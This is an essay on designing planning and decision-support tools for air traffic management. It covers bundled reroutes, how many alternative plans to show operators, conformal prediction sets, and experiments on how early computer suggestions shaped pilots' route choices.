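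Bundles can also save work when the changes are merely similar. During the DWR trial, four American flights left Dallas/Fort Worth over about an hour on the same detour. DWR proposed nearly the same shortcut for each, and a coordinator judged all four separately. No dispatcher was available to request the changes, and only one of the four flights got a similar shortcut, which the Fort Worth center issued on its own. Another coordinator, after three requests for single flights, asked the Command Center to lift the detour itself and estimated that this spared later flights 40 to 45 minutes. In both cases the useful decision was whether the detour was still necessary, which a list of single flights doesn't include.

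NASA then built a tool that groups such flights. Bilimoria, Hayashi and Sheth tested it in March 2017 with four retired traffic managers from the Houston en route center (*Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Dynamic Multi-Flight Common Route Advisories*). Each judged 30 recommendations in simulated traffic. A recommendation covered at least two flights and had to save three minutes per flight and ten in total; in one example, nine flights saved 53 minutes. The participants rated 37 percent acceptable as first shown and 81 percent after they edited the route. If they could only have answered yes or no, they would have lost more than half of the recommendations they eventually found acceptable.

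The traffic managers mostly edited the bundles for reasons the software didn't model. Some routes clipped the corner of a sector or ran along its boundary, which makes work for controllers on both sides, and others crossed a busy stream of departures. The managers rated their workload at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, but they had none of their usual duties during the test, and two of the four had used an earlier version of the software. The experiment supports letting traffic managers edit a bundle, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so during a storm while also answering phone calls.

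Pilots can also break up a bundle after it is approved. Under NASA's concept, the traffic manager approves the group, and then controllers offer each pilot the new route, which the pilot may decline. A refusal does no harm when every flight gains and any one of them can stay on its old route, but in the east-west swap it would overload the sector again.

When a bundle would be too large, the planner can re-solve instead. If somebody refuses a change, it keeps that flight on its existing route and recomputes the rest. In the swap, if one flight has already been moved into west but the other stays there, the planner must find a different aircraft to leave west or send the first one back. The computation may take only seconds, but the reviewer then receives new requests, some of which may undo changes they have just approved. The planner can avoid this by also keeping every accepted change fixed,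 though this leaves fewer options each time. It also needs the reason for the refusal. If the person objected to turbulence on the new route, they will probably refuse to put a second flight on it too.

This remedy depends on having enough time. In 44 DWR cases from 2014, an average of 11.9 minutes passed between the dispatcher's acceptance and the first time-saving change to the route. At that pace, a planner working two hours ahead could go through several rounds of refusal, but there would hardly be time for one with an aircraft about to enter the sector.

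Keeping spare capacity requires the least from the reviewer. If the plan puts nine aircraft in each sector and leaves one place free, accepting only half of a swap brings one sector to ten, which is still within its limit, and nobody has to act. However, two flights must wait or go elsewhere to free those places. One free place may also not be enough when there are more swaps. If the plan contains four swaps between the two sectors and each change has an 80 percent chance of being accepted, the chance that a sector goes over its limit is 64 percent without spare places and 17 percent with one in each. The reviewer may also be asked to delay a flight while the display shows room for it, so the display should mark the free place as a reserve.

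Bundling is the best remedy for two or three changes under one person's authority, while re-solving suits plans made hours ahead. Spare capacity is most useful close to the event, when there is no time to ask again.

### Who has the authority, and who has the data

Splitting a plan into small decisions also limits what each person sees. *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System*, by Smith, McCoy and Orasanu, describes how this went wrong on a Boeing 727 flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms moving down Florida and recommended a route along the east coast, ahead of the weather. The captain agreed and a controller approved it. The controller in the next sector refused the new route because of heavy traffic and sent the aircraft back to the west coast. That controller had no access to data that would have shown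 the weather problem further south.

The captain accepted and didn't tell the dispatcher at the time. The dispatcher had about 30 other flights and thought this one was settled. The storms then closed Miami, and every airport the aircraft could have diverted to was either closed or beyond the storms. Low on fuel, the crew flew through the line of storms in very heavy turbulence and landed without serious injuries. Given the traffic the sector controller could see, the refusal was reasonable. The dispatcher, who could have foreseen its consequences, heard about it only when the aircraft was already circling, waiting to land. A planning system would need to send each refusal back at once to whoever understands its consequences.

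Giving everyone all the data is only a partial solution. Smith and colleagues think that a weather display in the cockpit would probably have prevented this incident. But a person who receives the data for every possible problem has the oversized task that dividing the work was meant to avoid. A crew with its own weather display may also call the dispatcher less often, and so lose a second opinion.

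From 1992, airlines could ask the FAA before departure for routes other than its preferred ones. Traffic managers checked each request, so the decision stayed with the people who knew about congestion. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year, had 75 percent approved and estimated that it saved 13.4 million pounds of fuel. The procedure took a lot of staff time, and the airlines found it too cautious, but it taught their staff which routes were workable at which times of day.

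In 1995 the FAA let airlines file the routes they wanted, within limits, and stepped in only when there was a problem. Dispatchers could now choose routes but lacked the knowledge of traffic they needed to do so. One said it was "like shooting ducks in the dark." Smith and colleagues examined 267 regular flights of one airline over five months and found that 94 of them (35 percent) routinely burned more fuel than predicted. About a fifth of those 94 lost all the savings expected from the new route. The researchers acknowledge that the airline's prediction model may have been wrong for some flights, so they had students follow one city pair closely.

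Between Los Angeles and Dallas/Fort Worth, many dispatchers filed a shorter route north of the restricted airspace at White Sands. Each choice made sense on its own, but together the flights overloaded two sectors around the noon rush, so traffic managers moved some back to the southern route in mid-flight. They rerouted 39 percent of the observed flights of one scheduled noon arrival and 33 percent of another. When rerouted, the first burned 0.4 percent more fuel than it would have on the FAA's preferred route, instead of the expected 3.5 percent less. Smith and colleagues judge that the program's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks overall. They recommend showing dispatchers where bottlenecks regularly occur, afterwards if there is no time on the day.

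Better information doesn't resolve conflicts between competing airlines. A single flight crossing a busy departure stream can cut the departure rate by 10 to 15 percent, and the airline that saves fuel may not be the one whose flights are delayed. Smith and colleagues want a neutral referee to handle these conflicts while controlling as little as possible. When bad weather limited arrivals, the FAA used to hold particular flights on the ground. It later began to give each airline a number of arrival slots and let the airline decide which flights would use them. This avoids the half-accepted swap, because the airport stays within its limit whichever flights the airline picks. The dispatcher has a real choice and can make it safely without understanding anyone else's schedule.

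Some linked changes can be made without persuading anyone. If an airline can't use a slot, a program called compression moves another airline's delayed flight into it and gives the first airline the later slot in return. Both airlines do at least as well as before, so the FAA can run the exchange under a rule agreed in advance.

In Smith and colleagues' last case, the choice falls to the traffic manager, who has the latest traffic data. On busy evenings, departures from New York could overload a high-altitude sector, and traffic managers used to stop all departures for about 45 minutes. Under a newer procedure, they warn the airlines at least two hours ahead. Each airline names the flights that must not fly low, for fuel or other reasons, and gives the others enough fuel for either altitude. Shortly before departure, the traffic manager picks two to four of the available flights and keeps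 them at 22,000 feet if their crews agree.

The airlines therefore give most of their refusals before anyone chooses the flights, so the traffic manager can plan around them. With SMART, the facility and then the airline answer after the system has made its recommendation. Asking airlines first which flights could take a detour would spare the reviewer many of the repeated requests that re-solving creates, and would leave fewer swaps half done. It would not suit every situation, because those flights would have to carry extra fuel for routes they may never fly.

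## How many alternatives to offer for one decision, and which

A planner can offer a person one answer or several for the same decision. Suppose a traffic manager must approve a plan for the flights that have to pass a storm this afternoon, and the planner has computed five (the figures are invented). Each plan is complete, so accepting one cannot leave a swap half done.

| Plan | Total delay (minutes) | Closest distance to the storm (nautical miles) |
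|---|---|---|
| A | 410 | 12 |
| B | 415 | 12 |
| C | 418 | 13 |
| D | 450 | 30 |
| E | 520 | 45 |

A, B and C are almost the same plan, and choosing among them only trades eight minutes of delay against one mile of clearance. If the storm grows by 20 miles toward the routes, all three fail, while D still has 10 miles of clearance and E has 25. Showing A, D and E lets a traffic manager decide how much delay to accept as protection against a bad forecast.

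### Rules for choosing what to show

The simplest rule gives each plan a score, *q*(*x*), and shows only the plan with the highest score. If less delay means a higher score, that plan is A. This gives the operator the least to read, and it works well if the score covers everything that matters. But an operator who dislikes A has no alternative to choose, and never learns that accepting 40 more minutes of delay would add 18 miles of clearance.

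Showing the *k* highest-scoring plans can give the traffic manager options that barely differ. With *k* = 3, the traffic manager gets A, B and C. Similar results are likely in practice, because a small change to a good plan usually gives another good plan. If 20 flights have four possible routes each, 60 plans differ from the best one by a single flight's route. Many of those 60 may score higher than the best plan that handles the storm differently.

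A third rule compares the goals separately. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The planner shows only the plans that no other plan dominates, which engineers call the Pareto set. A dominates B, which has the same clearance and five more minutes of delay. No plan dominates C, because it is a mile further from the storm than A. That leaves A, C, D and E, so the planner still shows the near-copy C.

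The planner can thin this set by ignoring small differences. It goes through the plans from shortest delay to longest and keeps a plan only if it has at least five miles more clearance than every plan already kept. C has only one mile more than A, so it is dropped. D has 18 miles more than A, and E has 15 more than D, so A, D and E remain. Somebody has to choose the five-mile threshold, and the method becomes less useful as the number of goals grows. Among 1,000 random plans with unrelated scores on each goal, about 7 are undominated with two goals, 29 with three and 76 with four. The rule can also delete a plan that is better on a goal nobody entered. For example, B might avoid clipping the corner of a busy sector, which was one of the reasons the retired Houston traffic managers gave for editing routes, but the planner would discard it before anyone saw it.

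Selection for difference builds the list one plan at a time. It starts with the best plan and then repeatedly adds the plan *x* with the highest value of

(1 − *w*) × *q*(*x*) + *w* × (the distance from *x* to the nearest plan already chosen)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. For the five plans, let quality run from 1 for A down to 0 for E, in proportion to delay. Let the distance between two plans be the difference in their storm clearance, divided by 33 miles, which is the largest difference. The rule then gives these lists:

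| Weight on difference | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | B | C |
| 0.5 | A | D | C |
| 0.7 | A | E | D |

A setting that the operator never sees therefore determines whether the screen shows the plans that would still work in a larger storm. How the planner measures the difference between plans matters as much as the weight it gives that difference. Two plans may look very different on a map, one going north of the storm and one south, but both may depend on the same airport reopening at five o'clock. A high weight on difference also favors strange plans, so the planner should first exclude any plan whose delay is unacceptable.

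### Lists whose length varies

The rules so far either fix the length of the list or let it depend on the goals. A prediction set instead grows when the computer's prediction is less certain. The usual method, conformal prediction, uses a model that gives each option a probability of being the right one. Each option's score is one minus that probability, so a high score marks an unlikely option. The system first computes the score of the right answer in each of *n* past cases where that answer is known. To include the right answer with probability 1 − α, it sorts these scores from low to high and takes number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. In a new case, it shows every option with a score at or below the threshold.

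With 99 past cases and a target of 90 percent, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If this is 0.85, every option with a probability of at least 0.15 qualifies. When the model gives A 0.34, B 0.22, C 0.20, D 0.16 and E 0.08, the traffic manager sees the first four. When it gives A 0.90, only A appears. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) explains that the guarantee holds for any model, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source. The guarantee may therefore not hold during an unusual storm.

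The guarantee also holds only on average. If four days in five are calm, a system can reach 90 percent by including the right plan on 97 percent of calm days and 62 percent of stormy ones. Flight plans also seldom have a single right answer on record. If the system treats the plans traffic managers chose in the past as the right answers, it predicts their habits, including the bad ones. Near-copies also split the probability, so the set can be long even when the planner assigns a high probability to one kind of plan.

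A newer variant avoids the need for a right answer. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) works with a set of likely outcomes for each possible action, and considers a rule that takes the action whose worst likely outcome is best:

choose the action *a* that maximises the minimum of *u*(*a*, *y*) over all outcomes *y* in its set

Here *u* is the value of the outcome. If the storm may grow by up to 20 miles, the worst case is failure for A, B and C, 450 minutes for D and 520 for E, so the rule picks D. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) also plans for the worst case. It starts from one set of plausible outcomes and chooses an action assuming the most harmful probabilities that the set's coverage allows. Both approaches still recommend only one action, though a more cautious one. Showing the set of likely outcomes next to each alternative would be more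 useful to a person who has to approve the plan, because they need to know that A takes 410 minutes but fails if the storm grows by 12 miles.

### Why more options are not always better

A longer list is more likely to contain the best plan, but it makes that plan harder to pick out. The next table uses invented probabilities to show the trade-off.

| Options shown | Chance that the best plan is among them | Chance that the operator then picks it | Chance of success |
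|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Three options work best, though only slightly better than two, and five work worse than either. An extra option helps only if it raises the first probability by a larger proportion than it lowers the second. Developers can estimate the first probability from past traffic, but they have to test people to find the second.

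The best number of options depends heavily on how people choose among them. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. An expert verifier recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set, so only coverage matters. A random guesser picks any member of the set with equal probability. With the invented figures, the verifier does best with five options, which give a 0.92 chance of success. The guesser does best with one, since a second option cuts the chance of success to 0.38. Operators presumably fall between the two, and nearer the guesser when they are busy.

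The table also counts every choice as right or wrong, which exaggerates some errors. Choosing B instead of A adds five minutes of delay, while choosing A before the storm grows may mean replanning the whole afternoon. Choosing the wrong plan from a list of near-copies therefore does little harm, and the list's main drawback is the time it takes to compare them. If each plan takes 40 seconds to read, five plans take over three minutes. A traffic manager working hours ahead can usually spare that time, but a controller usually can't.

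### When two judges are better than one

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) worked out the trade-off mathematically in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* In their model, an algorithm ranks *n* items, with some errors, and shows its top *k* to a person. The person has also ranked the items, with errors of their own, and picks whichever of the *k* they rank highest. If *k* is 1, the algorithm decides alone, and if *k* is *n*, the person does.

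They mainly use the Mallows model to describe the errors. In this model, the probability of a ranking with *d* pairs in the wrong order is proportional to e^(−φ*d*), so a higher φ means a more accurate judge. They prove that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make their errors independently, showing exactly two items always gives a better chance of choosing the best one than either would have alone.

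The gain from combining the two can be small. With three items and φ = 1, the person and the algorithm each rank the best item first 67 percent of the time on their own. When the person chooses from the algorithm's top two, they pick the best item 69 percent of the time. The top two include the best item 91 percent of the time, but the person sometimes picks the other one.

When the person and the algorithm are not equally accurate, the potential for a gain depends heavily on which is better. For three items with two shown, a person with φ = 1 gains from an algorithm whose φ is as low as about 0.77. The range that produces a gain is much narrower when the algorithm is more accurate. Donahue and colleagues prove a gain if the algorithm's φ is up to 1 percent higher than the person's, for people with φ no higher than 1. They rule out a gain if the algorithm's φ is at least 1 and exceeds the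 person's by 0.15 or more. The asymmetry arises because the person makes the final choice, so the person's errors directly affect the result. A planner adds up delays far more accurately than any traffic manager, but the accuracy that matters here is in finding the best plan overall, taking into account information the planner doesn't have.

The benefit disappears if the person relies too much on the algorithm's ranking, which Donahue and colleagues call anchoring. In the extreme case, the person treats the algorithm's order as the truth and only adds errors of their own. The pair then does worse than the algorithm alone, however many items the algorithm shows. In the three-item example, the success rate falls to 55 percent. In their five-item simulations of weaker anchoring, there is still a gain if the anchoring is slight or the list is short.

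This is an argument for showing alternatives without ranks or scores, at least until the operator has formed a view. But the operator then can't see whether the planner scored the first option slightly or far above the others. Hiding the ranks also doesn't make the two judgments independent. If the planner and the traffic manager rely on the same weather forecast, an error in the forecast can affect both judgments.

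### Experiments with short lists

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether lists of varying length help people more than lists of fixed length. They recruited 450 members of the public online, 50 for each of nine combinations of task and help. Participants named objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. Each participant had either no help, the model's top three answers, or a prediction set, which varied in length but had the same chance as the top three of containing the right answer. The researchers didn't show the model's scores or ranking.

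People were more accurate with prediction sets than with the top three answers in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1 percent with prediction sets and 55.4 percent with the top three. The sets were shorter on average, at 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their length also indicated the model's confidence. The main experiment cannot separate the effect of shorter sets from the effect of this signal, but a follow-up suggests that length matters. When the researchers increased the average set in the emotion task from 2.49 answers to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. People gained most when the set contained a single answer. Prediction sets did not consistently make people faster, and on two of the three tasks the model alone was more accurate than people who had its help.

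*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reported less encouraging results. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 images and could choose any of 1,000 labels, including ones the display did not suggest. On ordinary images, people using prediction sets were less accurate than people who saw the model's top answers with their probabilities. The sets gave some advantage, especially when they were small, on images that the researchers had distorted with effects such as blur, snow or frost, which made the model less reliable.

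The size of the sets may explain much of the disagreement. Cresswell and colleagues used 10 or 20 categories. With 1,000 labels, about one ordinary image in twenty produced a set of more than 100, too many for a shortlist. A planner with thousands of candidate plans could have the same problem, so it would need to remove near-copies before building a set. An unfamiliar storm, where a confident single answer is most likely to mislead, is more like the distorted images. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) identifies a more basic problem, that a prediction set doesn't determine how its user should choose from it. A traffic manager who knows that the list contains the right plan nine times out of ten still has no reason to prefer A or D.

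### A game in which each choice affects the next

Unlike labelling an image, rerouting a flight affects later decisions, because it changes the traffic they must deal with. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to rerouting, a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. The player puts out one burning square at a time while the fire spreads at random. An AI agent scores every burning square, and the system lets the player choose only among the better ones.

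The system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then shows every action within a margin ε of the best. It also adds a small random amount to the other scores to make the margin easier to tune. The player can choose any action when ε = 1, but has to follow the agent when ε is near 0. The researchers had 1,600 people play 16,000 games with different margins.

The best results came with ε around 0.1. Players then scored 29.65 percent better on average than people playing freely, and 2.31 percent better than the AI agent alone. Most of the gain over free play came from the agent, which was much better than unaided players, but people still added a little.

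The five storm plans show a weakness in this rule. A scores 1, B 0.95, C 0.93, D 0.64 and E 0, so a margin of 0.1 gives A, B and C, and D appears only when the margin reaches about 0.36. The rescaling also depends on the worst candidate. If the planner adds a much worse sixth plan, with 2,000 minutes of delay, A to E all come within 0.1 of the best and the operator sees five plans instead of three.

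Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one toy game. The more important gap for air traffic is that they compared a restricted choice with no help and with full automation, but not with a single recommendation that people could refuse, which is what tools such as Dynamic Weather Routes have offered. The gain over an ordinary recommendation is therefore unknown. The players also had no expertise and no responsibility for real aircraft. I expect the general trade-off to carry over to traffic managers, but not the specific margin or number of options.

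### What EUROCONTROL tried with controllers

In November 2002, EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, compared offering one option with offering several. Its prototype, the Conflict Resolution Assistant (CORA), suggested ways to separate two aircraft on converging paths. For each kind of maneuver (a turn, a climb or descent, or a change of speed), CORA found the smallest change an aircraft could fly to solve the conflict and built a range of solutions from there. Every solution had to bring the aircraft back to its original path (Flynn and Kauppinen, 2003, *CORA*).

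CORA then ranked the solutions with a quality index. The measures being considered for it included extra distance, time until the next loss of separation, the number of instructions the controller would have to give, and whether another controller had to agree. The display showed the best solution of each kind, such as the best turn and the best climb, which is a simple way to make the options differ. This suits controllers because different maneuvers tend to fail for different reasons. For example, a heavy aircraft may be unable to climb but able to turn easily. A system-wide planner could similarly offer one plan that relies mostly on ground delay and another that relies on reroutes.

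EUROCONTROL's *CORA COnflict Resolution Assistant Human Factors Lab experiments* (2003) reports an experiment in which ten controllers, six of them still active, tried three versions. One version showed only the best solution. The other two offered the five best by type, which the computer prepared in advance in one version and only on request in the other.

| Version | Solutions shown | Controllers who preferred it |
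|---|---|---|
| Automatic | One, which the system carried out unless the controller rejected it in time | 0 of 10 |
| User-driven | Five, calculated when the controller asked | 3 of 10 |
| Collaborative | Five, calculated in advance and shown on request | 7 of 10 |

The version with one option also acted by itself if the controller did nothing. That alone could explain why nobody chose it, so the result does not establish that controllers prefer several options. The controllers' ratings of how well they worked with the system did not differ significantly between versions. EUROCONTROL suggested several reasons, including that the controllers mostly watched, that they may not have been able to tell the designs apart, and that their preferences may have been political. Each scenario contained one conflict, and the controllers could not direct the traffic.

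The controllers preferred solutions sorted by type in the user-driven version and by quality in the collaborative one. They liked the collaborative version best, but under the theory of anchoring, its quality ranking would be better hidden. Their preferences don't show which order leads to better decisions, and the experiment didn't measure that. A useful test would give traffic managers the same scenarios with one plan, with three nearly identical plans and with three different plans. The managers could always refuse the plans offered, and some forecasts would turn out wrong.

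### How much choice the person still has

Whoever picks the shortlist arguably makes most of the decision. In the example with 20 flights and four routes each, specifying a complete plan is equivalent to answering 40 yes-or-no questions, two per flight, while choosing one of three plans is equivalent to answering fewer than two. This comparison overstates the problem, because almost all of the trillion possible plans are bad by anyone's standards. The problem is limited to the few discarded plans that a reasonable person might have preferred. For example, plans A, B and C all send the flights within 13 miles of the storm. If the screen shows only these three, the planner has already ruled out staying farther away, and the traffic manager approves that choice by picking any of them.

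This can happen without any intent to manipulate, because ranking by delay is enough. But a designer who favored A could also do it deliberately, by showing A next to E alone so that the only safer choice seemed to require 110 minutes of delay. With SMART, specialists in Washington also select which recommendations to pass on, so they have some of this influence too, though the facility leader may never speak to them.

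A system can let the operator choose an option outside the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people who classified blurry images into 16 categories. In the strict version, participants had to choose from a shortlist of categories, called a prediction set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them pick any category. Participants were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of competitive settings, even though they were bound to be wrong whenever the set left out the right answer.

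Those results don't justify restricting traffic managers to a list. The classifier was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for unaided people, and the participants had no information about the images that the classifier lacked. Choosing an answer outside the set therefore usually meant trusting the less accurate judgement. A facility leader who has just heard that a runway is closing may know something the software doesn't. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez defend restricted choice by pointing to systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions. But such protections make sense for actions that are almost always dangerous, and a plan that narrowly misses the shortlist may be good.

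The opposite worry is that people won't choose anything outside the list, even when they can. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, participants with prediction sets were free to choose any answer, but stayed inside the set 92 to 99 percent of the time. These rates were close to the stated chance that the set contained the right answer, but that doesn't mean participants left the set on the right occasions. The list may also shape what an operator thinks to look for, as a later section describes in pilots.

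Experienced staff seem to behave differently when they have a convenient way to change a proposal, as the Houston traffic managers did when they edited routes. A planner could make this easier by letting the operator change the criterion as well as the route. A traffic manager who sees A, B and C could ask for the least delay with at least 25 miles of clearance, and get a new plan, D. This gives the operator back much of the control over the shortlist without a manual search through a trillion plans. It takes time, so it suits decisions made hours ahead better than those a controller must make in minutes.

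A second reply is to state what the planner left out. None of the experiments above tested this. A sentence about the trade-off could help, though a count of omitted plans would be useless. An example is "Of the plans computed, none with less than 450 minutes of delay stays more than 13 miles from the storm." If only A, B and C were on the screen, the traffic manager would learn from that sentence that a safer kind of plan exists and roughly how much delay it involves. The planner can produce the sentence from the undominated plans with no further search.

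Such a statement can cover only the goals somebody gave the planner. If nobody entered avoiding sector corners as a goal, the planner can't report that B would have avoided one. An operator who knows about the corner would have to see B itself, or be able to ask for the plans the rule removed.

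## When the suggestion appears, and how it changes the search for alternatives

People who are free to choose any route still have to think of the alternatives themselves. If the computer's suggestion is on the screen from the start, they may stop looking sooner or judge every other route by comparison with it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from experiments in the early 1990s in which pilots and dispatchers replanned single flights around storms.

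### Thirty pilots and three versions of a flight planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a program that drew routes on a map over current and forecast weather. For any route, it worked out the most economical altitudes, the arrival time and the remaining fuel. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers assigned ten of them at random to each of three versions:

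- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one fix after another.
- The constraints version added a search tool. The pilot set the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both tools and also opened each case with a suggested route, which avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

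After about an hour and a half of training, everyone worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. Each case had a storm on or near the planned route. The numbers in the table are pilots out of ten. Routes that pass the weather on opposite sides count as different kinds, and a pilot is counted as having "worked out" a kind only if they produced a flight plan for it on the screen.

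| | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: worked out more than one kind of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: missed the faster northern side | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: worked out more than one kind | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one kind | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: chose the computer's side | 5 | 5 | 7 |
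| Case 4: worked out more than one kind | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### When the computer's route was good

In Case 1, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland, and all 30 pilots went north of it. The computer's route passed close to the storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a computed route chose it. Six of the ten sketchers kept farther away. Both choices were reasonable, but the sketchers, unlike most of the others, had considered that the forecast might be wrong.

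Layton and colleagues attribute this to how sketchers had to work. To choose the next fix, sketchers looked closely at the point where the route could turn back toward the destination. They could see how near the turn would bring them to the forecast storm, and some asked aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north. Pilots given a computed route mostly viewed the whole route on the national map, checked time and fuel, and accepted it. The researchers had expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't realised this would affect Case 1. They admit they overlooked the uncertainty themselves, much as the pilots with suggestions did.

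Case 2 shows a drawback of sketching. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the storm looked smaller on its southern side, but the southern routes had headwinds. Four sketchers chose southern routes, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three sketchers never opened the map of winds. Most of the sketchers drew routes on both sides of the storm, so they searched more than the other groups but still did worse. The computer was better at finding an efficient route because there were so many possible routes and so much data.

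### When the computer treated a forecast as certain

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a forecast gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged. A western route was safer, although it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. Four pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, as did three with the constraints version and one with the sketching version.

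Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a technical report on the same pilots, that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten. If the design had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 30 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups), so the difference is inconclusive by itself. The think-aloud records are more informative because they show how the pilots arrived at the poor route.

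Pilots in the automatic group looked at alternatives to the computer's route. Nine of the ten worked out more than one kind of route, more than in either of the other groups. That count may overstate how much they searched, since they started with one route already drawn and needed to add only one more, while a pilot sketching from scratch had to draw both. Several drew the western route but rejected it because of the moderate turbulence. They had no third route in mind, so they went back to the computer's.

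Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects. A person drops an option because it fails on one criterion, without comparing its overall merits with those of the others. This saves effort, but in Case 3 it favored the computer's suggestion. The computer had picked the eastern route because the forecast showed no turbulence along it, so any rival was likely to look worse on that measure. The eastern route's weakness, its dependence on the forecast, didn't appear among the figures the pilots compared.

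A pilot in the automatic group rejected a western route because of turbulence up to 29,000 feet and took the eastern one, though he said afterward that he would prefer the western route. A pilot in the constraints group also found turbulence on his western route, but he kept the route and raised the altitude of the affected leg.

Accepting bad advice from a computer is usually called "overreliance", a term Layton and colleagues consider too shallow to guide a designer. Most of the pilots in the automatic group had checked the computer's suggestion against an alternative rather than trusting it blindly, so reminding pilots to check would not address most of the mistakes. The mistakes suggest other changes, such as a warning when a route passes close to a developing storm, or a comparison of both routes on every criterion. Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer offer the best route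 on each side of the storm, so that the pilot must look at the weather to choose, but they add that pilots might then fixate on the options offered and miss a better one.

People can also choose poorly when they do more of the work themselves. One sketcher chose the eastern route without any suggestion, because he picked one fix at a time and never compared the two sides. He too said later that the west was clearly better. Another sketcher's route went east around the entire storm and needed 24 percent more fuel than the western route.

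Case 4 had far fewer plausible routes, and the design made little clear difference. The shorter way around an isolated storm was to the north, but the storm was slowly moving that way. Going south took three more minutes and about 2 percent more fuel, and ten of the 30 pilots thought the extra margin was worth it. Some pilots are more cautious than others, so refusing the suggestion here doesn't mean that the pilot or the computer made an error.

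### How much of this was timing

The constraints and automatic versions had the same tools and differed only in whether the computer made a suggestion before the pilot asked. The two groups mostly chose alike. Nine pilots in each group took the computer's route in Case 1, and three in one group and four in the other took the poor one in Case 3. This suggests that the early suggestion was not the main problem. The larger gap was between the pilots who had to build a route and those who could receive a complete one.

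Thinking briefly before asking for a suggestion may therefore offer little protection. One pilot in the constraints group looked at the radar in Case 1, decided to go north and only then used the search tool. He said the result was roughly what he had in mind, checked it for turbulence and precipitation, and accepted it. He had already chosen a direction, but only the pilots who had to draw the turn faced the question of how close to fly to the storm.

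In Case 3, pilots unexpectedly explored more when the suggestion appeared automatically. Nine of the ten who received one this way worked out a second kind of route, compared with three of the ten who had to ask. The unrequested suggestion may have given pilots something to test, while those who set the limits themselves may have seen the result as the answer to their own question. With groups this small, this is only a possible explanation.

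### Dispatchers, and where brittleness comes from

Airline dispatchers also replan flights in the air, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 27 of them. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports that the repeat was otherwise identical. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) then analyzed the 57 participants from both experiments together. It concludes that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation can change how they assess both the situation and the alternatives. When the suggestion is poor, this can strongly push them toward a poor decision.

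Adding the dispatchers makes it less likely that the first result was specific to pilots, but the sample may still be too small. If the dispatchers were split evenly, the combined data had 19 people per design, and a difference between 40 and 10 percent would still be of borderline statistical significance. The dispatchers also used the same software on the same cases, so the evidence about bad advice still comes largely from one case, a storm over Texas.

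The paper is about brittleness, the failure of a system in situations its designers didn't model, and distinguishes several causes. Designers may not foresee a situation, or may knowingly use a simplified model to save time or money. They may foresee the situation but misjudge what the program will do in it. Programmers may also fail to build what the designers intended. The eastern route came from a simplified model that couldn't represent uncertainty in a forecast.

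The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. This works best if the person judges independently of the program, but the experiments suggest that people do this less when they are given a complete route. A similar problem could arise in a system-wide plan if the program treats the storm forecast as certain and sends many flights through one gap. A facility leader who sees a single recommended reroute would have even less reason than Layton's pilots to ask whether the gap will stay open.

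### Letting the person plan first

Critiquing reverses the order. The person makes a plan, and the computer compares it with its own rules or calculations and comments only where it finds a problem. It can do this when the plan is finished or after each step. By the time the computer comments, the person has looked at the data and has a plan of their own to defend or change.

Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested this approach in blood banks, where technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. The technologist marked antibodies in the program as ruled out or still possible. The program displayed a message if a step broke a standard rule or the final answer didn't fit the test results. Technologists who received these messages made fewer wrong identifications than those who used the same software without them.

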